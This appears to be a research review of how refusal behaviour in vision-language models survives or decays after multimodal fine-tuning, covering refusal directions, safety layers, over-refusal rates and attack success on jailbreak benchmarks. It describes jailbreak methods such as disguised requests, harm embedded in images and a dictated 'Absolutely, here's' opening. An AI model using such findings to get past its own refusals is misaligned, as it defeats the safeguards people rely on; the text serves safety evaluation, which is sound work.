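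Newer models refuse harmful text much more reliably, but their refusals still seem to depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) paired the same unsafe picture with two prompts that had the same intent, one openly harmful and one innocently phrased. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions produced hidden states that were similar in general meaning but far apart along the refusal axis, with the openly harmful wording much closer to refusal.

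They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. In the layers where refusals form, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text, while image tokens with harmful content received 2.98% of the attention given to the image. Those percentages have different totals, and an image may supply hundreds of tokens, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. It still fits the finding that the wording affected the models more than the picture did.

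Adding an image may make some newer models refuse more often and others less often. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten such models, in which a blank image increased refusals of harmful requests in some and reduced them in others.

### What a common shift does to refusals

An example with invented numbers shows why the size and sign of the shift both matter. On the scale where accepted text averages 0 and refused text averages 1, the model in this example refuses anything above 0.5. Adding a picture moves every request by 0.35, either towards "safe" or towards refusal.

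| Request | Text only | Picture shifts it towards "safe" | Picture shifts it towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to sharpen a kitchen knife | 0.20, answered | −0.15, answered | 0.55, refused |
| How to get into someone else's phone | 0.60, refused | 0.25, answered | 0.95, refused |
| How to build a pipe bomb | 0.95, refused | 0.60, refused | 1.30, refused |

With a shift towards "safe", the model loses only the middle refusal. A test containing only requests as blatant as the pipe bomb would show no loss. With a shift towards refusal, the model still refuses every harmful request, but it now also refuses to help with a kitchen knife. An evaluator who measured only the attack success rate would miss this new refusal.

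More generally, when the shift is towards "safe", a refusal survives if

position in text − threshold > size of shift

The order of the requests doesn't change in either case, so moving the threshold by 0.35 in the same direction would restore the original behaviour. The coloured pictures are useful for estimating how far the threshold needs to move.

In real models, the probability of refusal rises gradually with the refusal signal, and two images can shift the same request by different amounts. In LLaVA-1.5, the retrained probe's 65% accuracy suggests that the ordering of requests had also partly broken down, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

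### Harmfulness and refusal are different signals

Token position is another possible reason for conflicting results. Zou's and D'Incà's groups both say they used the last token of the input, so position explains their disagreement only if their prompts ended differently. One set might have ended with the user's last word and the other with the marker that opens the model's reply, and those positions carry different information, at least in text models.

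Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared how a model represents harmfulness and refusal by examining its hidden states on requests it had wrongly accepted or refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for wrongly accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, they resembled those for requests the model had accepted. The hidden states for wrongly refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for refused requests at the second. So the hidden state at the end of the instruction mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while the one just before the reply reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

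The difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish their effects, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

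A commenter on the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it, so the refusal direction may only make negative words more likely. The researchers accepted that this was possible. Their test still shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, but it is less clear that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse.

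Mishra and colleagues tested the separation on 15 text models. They looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered, and checked whether a score computed from each model's hidden states matched that model's own decision. Their statistic is 0 if both models have the same scores, and it reaches about 0.45 when the score is instead the probability that a model's reply begins with a refusal. For the hidden-state score, it was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. In a layer-by-layer analysis of the position just before the reply, the link to the model's decision appeared only about 40% to 50% of the way through the network.

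Chua and colleagues also found that the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged in the later layers. The general pattern recurred in five model families. A probe on the middle layers, like the one Zou and colleagues used, may therefore mix the two.

This suggests that refusal can fail in two ways with images. The picture may never register as harmful, or it may register without leading to a refusal. Xiao and colleagues read 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B and found both kinds of reply. The reply ignored the dangerous part of the picture in 37% of cases, and in the other 63% it engaged with the risky content but missed the implications. For example, the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its components. The same two signals may explain these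 replies, but that is a guess, because the studies of separate directions all used text models.

A signal that predicts refusals may not cause them. Li and colleagues used probes to select 1,800 to 2,300 neurons per model whose activity distinguished refused harmful requests from answered safe ones. Causal tests on the highest-ranked candidates confirmed only 48 to 130 neurons for text requests and 0 to 9 for pictures. Interfering with the text neurons also lowered the refusal rate for harmful pictures shown with a neutral question by an average of 20 percentage points, so refusals of pictures seem to depend partly on the text mechanism.

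Other parts of the network may contribute as well. Li and colleagues estimate that about five directions account for refusals of harmful text, compared with at least 50 for harmful pictures. The text estimate is uncertain, because in Qwen2.5-VL the text effect was only 5 to 7 percentage points. But if harmful pictures can trigger refusals through many directions, the model may still refuse a picture that scores low on the text refusal direction.

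### Running the check on a new model

1. Compute the refusal direction from text in both the original backbone and the combined model. With a frozen backbone they will be identical. A low cosine between them means that multimodal fine-tuning has changed how the model represents refusal, even for text.
2. Put new text requests on the scale and find where refusals begin from the model's actual replies. The threshold need not be 0.5. Include borderline requests, since a moderate shift affects those first.
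3. Run each request with a caption, with a plain coloured picture and with the real picture. Keep the wording otherwise the same. The coloured pictures show what any image does, and the captions show where the request would fall if its content were in words.
4. Take measurements at the end of the instruction and just before the reply, in several layers from the middle onwards. At the first position, use a harmfulness direction computed there.
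5. Report the average shift separately from the gap between harmful and harmless requests. A new threshold can correct a shift, but it can't restore a lost gap.
6. Strengthen the part of the hidden state that lies along the refusal direction and see whether refusals rise more for harmful pictures than for harmless ones. D'Incà and colleagues found that they did at the vast majority of layers in all three models, which is evidence that the text refusal signal can still affect replies when a picture is present.

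## Predict which refusals and honest behaviours will carry over

The measurements of fit and of the refusal signal lead to five predictions about a new vision-language model. Many relevant results were public before anyone could have made these predictions, so agreement with older models is weak evidence for them. The predictions are more useful for a model nobody has tested yet, provided the evaluator writes down the expected refusal rates before running it.

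### Prediction 1: with a frozen backbone, replies to text alone stay the same

This one has a proof. Let θ be the backbone's weights, including its table of word vectors. A text prompt becomes a sequence of vectors h₀ from that table, and layer k computes

hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁; θ)

In the combined model, a prompt without a picture gives the projector nothing to convert, so the backbone receives the same h₀. Freezing means that the new weights θ′ equal θ. If the states match after layer k − 1, they match after layer k as well:

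h′ₖ = fₖ(h′ₖ₋₁; θ′) = fₖ(hₖ₋₁; θ) = hₖ

If attaching the vision encoder leaves the language model's weights unchanged, the original and combined models compute the same activations and next-token probabilities for the same text-only prompt. This holds after each new token is added, so every possible reply keeps its old probability, whether it is a refusal, an over-refusal, an admission of uncertainty or a mistake. The Gemma model that Venhoff and colleagues joined to CLIP through a linear projector meets this condition.

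If an evaluator finds a difference, one of the premises has failed. The new system may wrap prompts in a different template, or insert a blank placeholder image when the user attaches none. Its developers may have used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged but adds small trained matrices to them. For this purpose, that counts as changing the backbone. It is best to compare next-token probabilities, since sampled replies can differ by chance, and to allow for tiny rounding differences between machines.

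### Prediction 2: if training changes the backbone, text refusals fall as the layers they depend on change

The idea that refusals depend on particular layers comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which reports that a few adjacent middle layers are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. In Llama-2 Chat 7B, which has 32 layers, it places them at layers 6 to 14.

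Lee and colleagues gave this model harmful questions before and after multimodal fine-tuning and compared its hidden states at each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the early layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. When they repeated the training, freezing layers 6 to 14 preserved more of the text refusals but helped only modestly with pictures. Freezing layers 15 to 31, where the states had changed most, did not prevent the decline in refusals. The average similarity across the whole network would therefore be a poor predictor of whether refusals survive, because much of the change happens in layers that seem to matter less for refusal.

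Across checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, text refusals should fall as the hidden states for harmful requests drift in the layers that matter for refusal, starting with refusals of borderline requests. The prediction would be wrong if the hidden states in those layers drifted a lot with no loss of refusals, or if refusals fell just as much with those layers frozen. Developers should measure drift along the refusal direction as well as by cosine similarity, because a hidden state can change in many ways unrelated to refusal.

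The safety layers are hard to locate. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tried to repeat the procedure for finding them. It multiplies the weights of a block of layers by a constant, extends the block one layer at a time, and counts how many harmless requests the model refuses. For Llama 2, the count should peak where the safety layers end, but the peak fell at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending on the set of harmless requests. The more general claim did hold up. With ten different sets of harmful questions, the model's states for harmful and harmless requests began to separate in the middle of the network. But the range 6 to 14 is not a reliable guide to other models, and its upper end is doubtful even for Llama 2.

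Some evidence also goes against the prediction. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave captions of harmful pictures to three vision-language models and their text backbones, and asked for a description of the harmful content. From the backbones to the vision-language models, the share of replies that a judge considered safe fell by less than 3 percentage points in each of seven categories. One of the three models, InstructBLIP, doesn't test the prediction, because its developers kept the text model frozen. Its largest fall, 2.5 points, presumably reflects noise or a difference in set-up, so the similar falls in the other two models may also mean little. The results for those two are still hard to reconcile with prediction 2 unless the models' relevant layers barely changed, which Xu and colleagues did not measure.

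### Prediction 3: an irrelevant image moves refusals by its common shift

Adding a plain picture moves all requests by a roughly common amount along the refusal direction, as in the earlier example with the kitchen knife and the pipe bomb. Call that shift s, positive towards refusal, and call the threshold for refusing t. The refusal rate with an irrelevant image should then be

predicted rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[position(xᵢ) + s > t]

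where position(xᵢ) is where request i falls in text alone, and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The same s goes into the formula for harmful and for harmless requests, so a single measurement predicts both the lost refusals and the over-refusals.

Suppose that 12 of 100 harmful requests lie less than 0.35 above the refusal threshold, and that adding a grey square shifts every request by 0.35 towards "safe". The refusal rate should fall by 12 percentage points, and the model should stop refusing those 12 requests in particular. It should refuse almost none of the requests it used to answer. The prediction fails if the refusal rate moves in the opposite direction from the shift s, or if the model stops refusing blatantly harmful requests as often as borderline ones. The sign of s differs between models, so the evaluator has to measure it for each one.

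Placing the picture after the request offers a further check. If the backbone is frozen, the hidden states over the request's words are exactly the same as they were without a picture, because no position draws on later ones. The harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction therefore stays the same, and the picture can affect only what comes later, including the refusal signal just before the reply. If refusals still disappear, the loss occurred after the harmfulness signal formed.

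### Prediction 4: harm shown only in the picture goes unrefused if its meaning becomes text-like too late

Safety training on text taught the backbone to refuse based on meanings that are available at a certain depth. A picture's meaning may take a text-like form only in later layers, after most of the computation that leads to a refusal. Let a be the layer where the picture's meaning becomes text-like, and b the last layer where such a meaning can still trigger a refusal. If a > b, the model will probably fail to refuse a harmful picture.

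Two published figures appear to fit:

| Measurement | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layers in Llama-2 Chat 7B | 6 to 14 of 32 | 19% to 44% |
| Image tokens become text-like in Gemma-2-2b | 18 of 26 | 69% |

In a model with 32 layers, 69% of the depth is about layer 22, eight layers after the safety layers end. This is weak evidence because the two figures come from different models, which differ in size, in training and in whether the backbone was frozen. Layers at the same fractional depth may not do the same work in both. Kravets and colleagues' Llama-3.1 version never showed the convergence at all, so Gemma's 69% can't be applied to a Llama model. The 44% figure is just as uncertain. If the safety layers in Llama 2 ended at layer 24 or 29, as two of the replication's peaks suggest, the picture's meaning would be available before they end. The Gemma figure also describes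 image positions only, and the model may copy the relevant information to the text positions earlier.

It is better to take both measurements in one model, as Xu and colleagues did. They converted the hidden state at each layer j into word probabilities Pⱼ, using the matrix that normally produces the model's output, and computed how much each word w gained over the previous layer:

Dⱼ(w) = log( Pⱼ(w) / Pⱼ₋₁(w) )

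The start of a refusal was defined as the first layer where an apology word gained more probability than any other word. Blocking attention to the harmful words in the layers around that point damaged text refusals more than blocking it elsewhere, which is decent evidence that the method finds layers that matter for refusal. At the same layers, the hidden states for a picture and its caption had a low cosine similarity. Adding the caption's average hidden state to the image tokens raised the share of safe replies, most of all at those layers.

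That last experiment is less decisive than it looks, because adding the caption's state supplies the harmful content as text, which could produce refusals whether or not lateness was the original problem. The researchers also judged the cosine to be low by comparing it with CLIP's score for the same pairs, but cosines from different networks aren't on the same scale. They located the layers by prompting the models to apologise if the input was harmful, so spontaneous refusals might form in other layers.

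*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) properly tested the same reasoning on factual recall. Its hypothesis came from two earlier findings: text models retrieve facts about a named thing in early layers, and image tokens become text-like only in later ones. A model that recognises a glacier in a photograph should therefore have trouble recalling which country it is in, even if its text backbone can answer when given the glacier's name. The researchers compared 14 models on pictures and equivalent text, excluding questions where the model had misidentified the picture, and 11 did worse with pictures. This is close to a prediction made in advance, but earlier work had already reported the loss for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the test didn't cover refusal.

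| Model | Correct from text | Correct from picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |

The losses were larger in models where the object's identity became readable later. Simple classifiers could read it from the early layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but did poorly on the LLaVA-style models until the middle or late layers. The researchers also copied early-layer outputs from the text backbone into LLaVA-style models, on questions that only the backbone had answered correctly. This repaired 35% of the failures, against 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. This delay therefore seems to be a cause of the losses, but probably not the only one.

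For refusals, this suggests that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B should respond to a harmful picture and its caption more similarly than LLaVA does. But comparing models cannot isolate the effect of timing, because the newer ones may have had safety training on pictures. A cleaner test is to have one model name what the picture shows before it answers, so that the name enters the backbone as text from the first layer. On factual questions, reasoning in writing first raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 28% to 43% with pictures, while its text backbone rose only from 30% to 35%. If recognising an object late also makes the model less likely to refuse, naming the object first should raise refusals for harmful pictures much more than for captions.

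An all-or-nothing version of prediction 4 is probably too crude for newer models. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that, in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B, harmful text produced the strongest response along the refusal direction and harmful images produced a moderate one. Since some of the signal gets through, the model would probably still refuse some harmful images, though fewer than harmful text requests. The measurement used the highest value over the last three prompt tokens, which may mix the signal for harm with the signal for refusing.

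A model would refute the prediction if pictures became text-like late in it but it still refused them as often as their captions. A model in which pictures become text-like early but which fails to refuse them would not refute it, because on this account becoming text-like early enough is necessary for refusal but not sufficient, as the earlier firearm example shows.

### Prediction 5: honesty about written facts follows the text rules, and honesty about pictures has no text-trained habit to inherit

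The proof for prediction 1 also applies to factual questions asked in text alone. If the backbone stays frozen, a model that admits it doesn't know a village's population will still admit it after the vision encoder is attached. If training changes the backbone, the model should admit this less reliably as the layers behind the behaviour change, by the reasoning of prediction 2. Refusals may depend on different layers, so the two behaviours could decline at different rates.

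Text training never rewarded a model for checking a picture or for saying that a face is too blurred to read, so any habit of describing only what is visible would have to come from multimodal training. LLaVA's multimodal training offered little practice in this.

The strict version of this prediction may be too strong. A text model can learn to say that a passage doesn't contain the answer, and it might treat a picture as a kind of passage. A researcher could test this on a model in which only the projector was trained, and only on captions, so that no later training could have supplied the habit. The researcher would ask the model the colour of a car that is outside the frame, both with the picture and with a caption that leaves the car out. If the model admits equally often, or nearly so, in both cases that it cannot tell, the habit carried over and the prediction is wrong.

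Questions that test honesty about pictures must be harmless, or a safety refusal could be mistaken for honesty. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses benign questions that the picture cannot answer, and counts a refusal on safety grounds as policy spillover, not as recognition that evidence is missing. It also computes a separate direction from the model's own answers and refusals on these questions. The refusal direction from harmful text was not designed to measure whether a model recognises missing evidence, so an evaluator shouldn't use it to predict honesty about pictures.

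Facts about a thing shown in a picture fall between the two halves of the prediction. A model that recognises a glacier but cannot recall which country it is in has lost access to knowledge. It becomes dishonest only if it confidently names a country anyway. Accuracy scores do not distinguish this dishonesty from the loss of access.

### The modality gap as a predictor

Yang and colleagues tested whether a similarity score predicts safety by comparing the modality gap, measured with MIR, with the attack success rate on 750 harmful text requests, each paired with a related photograph. Across models, the correlation was 0.71 when they measured the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 when they measured it after the first training stage. The second result is more useful for prediction because the gap can be measured before the model is finished.

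These correlations rest on only a handful of models. Yang and colleagues count five but name four. They found no public first-stage checkpoint for ShareGPT4V, so they trained that model themselves on a quarter of its data. The five checkpoints below have only three distinct gaps after the first stage, because the two versions of each LLaVA size share a starting point:

| MIR after first stage | Model | MIR after full fine-tuning | MIR after LoRA fine-tuning |
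|---|---|---|---|
| 2.48 | ShareGPT4V | 2.53 | not listed |
| 2.69 | LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 2.71 | 2.80 |
| 3.35 | LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 3.09 | 3.81 |

Even with five independent models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.71 would run from about −0.46 to 0.98. The gap is also smaller in both 13-billion-parameter LLaVA models than in either 7-billion-parameter one, and a larger backbone might refuse more often for unrelated reasons.

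Changing the modality gap within one model gives better evidence. When Yang and colleagues trained the projector to shrink the gap, the attack success rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on those requests, where the harm was in the text. On FigStep, which prints the harmful request inside the picture, the rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%. So the modality gap may help predict how an accompanying image disturbs refusals of harmful text requests (prediction 3), but it seems to have little bearing on harm that appears only in the picture.

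### Four conditions to run

An evaluator can test the first four predictions with one set of harmful requests in four conditions:

| Condition | Model | Input | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | original text model | request in text | baseline |
| B | vision-language model | same text | B against A: predictions 1 and 2 |
| C | vision-language model | same text and a blank image | C against B: prediction 3 |
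| D | vision-language model | neutral text, harm in the picture | D against C: prediction 4 |

If R is the refusal rate in each condition, the total loss splits into three parts:

R_A − R_D = (R_A − R_B) + (R_B − R_C) + (R_C − R_D)

Leaving out a condition merges two of the parts. Xu and colleagues ran A, B and D. Qwen-VL-Chat gave safe replies to 87% of captions about guns but to only 6% of pictures of guns, and without condition C nobody can say how much of that fall any picture would have caused. (Their task was also an odd one, since describing a photograph of a gun or a glass of beer is often harmless.)

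Condition D changes the wording as well as the picture, and wording alone has a large effect on refusals. It therefore needs a control that keeps the neutral question and the blank image but describes the picture's content in a caption. Each harmful request also needs a matching harmless request in every condition, to detect over-refusal. The scorer, system prompt and sampling settings should stay the same throughout.

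Each condition uses the same requests, so the evaluator can count individual changes. If the model stops refusing b of the N requests and starts refusing c others, the refusal rate falls by (b − c)/N, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/N. With 500 requests, 30 lost refusals and 10 new ones, the rate falls by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The separate counts matter particularly for prediction 3, because 30 losses and 30 gains would leave the refusal rate unchanged, yet a common shift could not have produced both.

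For prediction 5, conditions A to C can use factual questions, including some to which the original model replies that it cannot answer. Condition D uses harmless questions about details that the picture doesn't show. Its control uses captions that omit the same details.

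## Test refusals of text-only requests after multimodal fine-tuning

Text refusals are the easiest part to test. An evaluator gives the original text model and the vision-language model the same harmful requests without an image (conditions A and B above) and compares the replies. Only a few published studies seem to have done exactly this, all with text models from 2023. They found that the rate of harmful replies rose by about 2 to 47 percentage points.

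### A large loss despite filtered data

Lee and colleagues tried to rule out the most obvious cause of a loss, harmful training data. Before attaching an encoder to Llama-2 Chat 7B, they ran every question and answer in the LLaVA datasets through Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They also ran the pictures through a detector for explicit images, and dropped any example that either classifier flagged. Refusals still fell sharply:

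| Measure | Llama-2 Chat 7B | After multimodal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, SorryBench | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Attack success rate, average | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts | 68.0% | 19.6% |

The average combines two tests with very different results. SorryBench consists mostly of plainly worded harmful requests, while WildJailbreak uses requests disguised with tricks that users have tried on chatbots. WildJailbreak must get almost 90% of the weight to produce the published averages, so the rise from 10.4% to 54.4% mainly reflects disguised requests. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to about a quarter of the plainer SorryBench requests.

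The model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages was 51.4% both before and after fine-tuning, so general damage to the network can't explain the lost refusals.

The starting figure of 68.0% for over-refusal is doubtful. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same 250 harmless prompts to Llama-2 Chat 7B and found that it answered 68.4% of them, so it refused about 32%. A different system message or scorer could explain the gap. Both groups agree that over-refusal fell after fine-tuning, but the fall may be much smaller than the reported drop from 68.0% to 19.6%.

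### What freezing the safety layers saved

Lee and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with different blocks of the 32 layers frozen:

| Frozen layers | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% |

Freezing layers 15 to 31 kept more than half the network out of training but did not reduce the loss of refusals, so the benefit of freezing layers 6 to 14 can't come simply from changing fewer weights. A general increase in caution doesn't explain the benefit either, since over-refusal rose by only 2 points.

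The size of the benefit is less certain. The row with nothing frozen should describe the same model as the earlier table, but its text figure is 58.6%, not 54.4%. Depending on which is right, freezing the safety layers prevented 13 or 17 points of the loss, roughly a third. With Vicuna as the backbone, it prevented 11 points out of 47. With Llama 2, the benefit for images was about 6 points, and the model still failed more than 90% of the time.

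Most of the loss may have remained because refusing depends on two steps, recognising harm in the middle layers and turning that into a refusal in the later ones. Freezing one block leaves the other free to change, and damage to either could be enough to cause the loss. Freezing layers 6 to 31 together would test this, but would probably leave too little of the network trainable for good performance on pictures.

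The drop in hidden-state similarity to about 0.5, which began early in the fine-tuning, is weaker evidence about these layers than the freezing experiment. Lee and colleagues compared the states at the last position, but they do not make clear whether that position is in the question or the reply. If it is in the reply, a refusal and a helpful answer would produce different states whatever caused the model to change its answer.

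### Harmful examples explain part of it

Zong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on released models, with identical text, no image, and the temperature at 0 to reduce randomness. They used 500 blatantly harmful instructions from a set called AdvBench, and both halves of XSTest:

| Model | AdvBench answered | Harmful XSTest answered | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (text model) | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
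| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Vicuna 13B (text model) | 0.4% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.1% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, cleaned data | 1.7% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B (text model) | 0.0% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

Every vision-language model answered more requests of every kind than the text model it was built from. Zong and colleagues offer two explanations. The multimodal fine-tuning data contained harmful examples, and fine-tuning caused the models to forget some of their earlier safety training.

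An earlier version of Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data, including explicit sexual material and jailbreak prompts. That is fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the roughly 665,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning set, although the classifier probably missed some. Retraining without the flagged examples recovered 4 of the 17 points that the 7-billion-parameter model had lost on harmful XSTest prompts. The larger model recovered 3.5 of 4.5 points, but that is a difference of seven replies on 200 prompts.

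The harmful examples seem to have mattered more with LoRA. After training on the original data, the LoRA version of the smaller LLaVA answered 31.0% of harmful XSTest prompts, compared with 26.5% for the fully fine-tuned version. With the cleaned data, the rates were similar, at 21.5% and 22.5% respectively. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few examples. This may partly explain MiniGPT-v2's large loss, since its developers used LoRA.

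They attribute the rest of the loss to forgetting, in which refusals fade as the weights change because almost nothing in the data rewards refusing. Lee and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since filtering the data beforehand didn't prevent a large loss.

The pictures may contribute little to the loss of refusals. Zong and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a text model on even a small amount of text can weaken its refusals. A useful control would be to replace every training picture with a caption and fine-tune the backbone on the same questions and answers. Neither group ran that control, so nobody knows how much of the loss is specific to vision.

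### Forgotten, or only less likely?

Fine-tuning could weaken a model's ability to recognize harmful requests, or it could leave that ability intact but make the model more likely to answer them. These problems need different treatment. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) argue that the model can still recognize harmful requests but has become more likely to comply. They say that instruction data creates a "compliance bias" because nearly every example in it follows the user's instructions.

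To test this, they took 2,000 harmless questions about medical images and replaced each answer with a plain refusal. They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B further on the mixture. The model then refused 82.0% of harmful XSTest prompts, up from 75.5%, and 9.6% of harmless ones, up from 8.0%. The new examples contained no information about which requests were dangerous, so the model must have kept some ability to recognize them. The recovery was only partial, since the original Vicuna refused 90.5% of the harmful prompts in Zong and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues also say that correcting the bias without adding safety knowledge does little for text-only requests.

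Zong and colleagues' figures allow another check. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling two kinds of input apart, separates the ability to distinguish them from the willingness to respond. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If fine-tuning only moved the threshold for refusing, both shares would fall and d′ would stay about the same. Applied to the XSTest figures above, the formula gives:

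| Text model and vision-language model | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| Vicuna 13B and LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B and MiniGPT-v2 | 2.36 | 2.19 |

Differences this small are well within sampling error for a few hundred prompts. These figures suggest that the fine-tuned models distinguished harmful from harmless text about as well as before, but were more likely to answer in general.

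Zong and colleagues found refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their results could also mean that the model had started to word its refusals differently. Lee and colleagues' results for Vicuna are hard to explain by a change in the threshold for refusing, because attack success rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%. Most of the lost refusals were of disguised requests, so the model may have kept its ability to judge plain requests but become worse at recognizing disguised ones.

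### Why some studies found almost no loss

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, report that LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe replies to only 1.9% of harmful text requests. Lee and colleagues' figure for the same model is 58.7%. Lining up the published tests of this one model resolves most of the conflict:

| Prompts | Judge | Vicuna 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Source |
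|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe, plain harmful requests | Llama 3.1 | not tested | 1.9% | Liu, Shang and colleagues |
| AdvBench | phrase search | 3.3% | 6.5% | Zong and colleagues |
| JailbreakLLMs, collected jailbreak prompts | Llama 3.1 | not tested | 12.7% | Liu, Shang and colleagues |
| XSTest, harmful half | phrase search | 9.5% | 26.5% | Zong and colleagues |
| SorryBench and WildJailbreak | Llama Guard 3 | 11.6% | 58.7% | Lee and colleagues |
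| AdvBench with a dictated opening | phrase search | 69.4% | 78.3% | Zong and colleagues |

In the last row, the prompt told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". The backbone and the training recipe are the same in every row, so only the prompts and the judges can explain the range from 1.9% to 78.3%.

The choice of prompts probably matters most. VLSafe and AdvBench contain requests that a safety-trained model refuses by a wide margin, so a moderate loss of safety barely changes the refusal rate. XSTest and WildJailbreak include requests closer to the threshold for refusal. The dictated opening already got Vicuna to comply most of the time, so its refusal rate could not fall much further.

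The judges seem unlikely to have caused the difference. Liu, Shang and colleagues told their judge to treat "safe" as equivalent to a refusal, which if anything should have raised their unsafe rate. Wang and colleagues tried a version of Llama Guard on image attacks and got lower success rates than with phrase matching, because it didn't classify some sensitive topics as harmful. So Lee and colleagues found the larger loss using a kind of judge that may be more lenient.

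The backbone made little difference in Lee and colleagues' tests. Llama-2 Chat lost 44 points and Vicuna 47, although Meta had put Llama-2 Chat through extensive safety training and Vicuna had much less. Size may matter more, since on harmful XSTest prompts the larger LLaVA lost 4.5 points and the smaller one 17. The effect of the learning rate is unknown because none of these studies varied it while holding the rest constant. Lee and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for one pass over the data.

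The fall of less than 3 points that Xu and colleagues reported came from the unusual captioning task described earlier, so it doesn't show that ordinary refusals survived.

### Which model counts as the backbone?

The 1.9% that Liu, Shang and colleagues report for LLaVA's "LLM backbone" comes from running LLaVA without an image. Multimodal fine-tuning had already changed LLaVA's language weights, and the study did not test the original Vicuna. They labeled condition B as condition A, so their comparison could not detect any loss from the changed weights.

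This mistake can make a repair look more complete than it is. A method that brings a model with images back to "the level of its LLM backbone" may only have brought it back to the level of a weakened model. The reverse error is to overestimate how much safety was lost. Wang and colleagues found that Yi-VL-6B refused only 41.5% of harmful XSTest prompts, but its text model may have refused just as rarely.

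*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared vision-language models with their original text models, but always gave the vision-language models an image. The pairs were LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 and InternLM2-Chat 7B. Each model received 40 questions about prohibited topics, alone and with each of four jailbreak prompts in front. The researchers labelled all 1,800 replies by hand, which avoids most of the problems with automatic judges, though their agreement was only moderate.

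All three vision-language models gave harmful replies more often than their backbones. For LLaVA, the difference was 27.5 percentage points with jailbreak prompts and 6 points without them, which is only two or three replies out of 40. The researchers used a blank white picture to simulate text-only input. But a blank picture can change refusals, so their comparison combines the effect of changed weights with the effect of adding an image. It supports the general finding that refusals weaken most on disguised requests, but it doesn't show how much of the loss would occur with text alone.

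### Released models with frozen language weights

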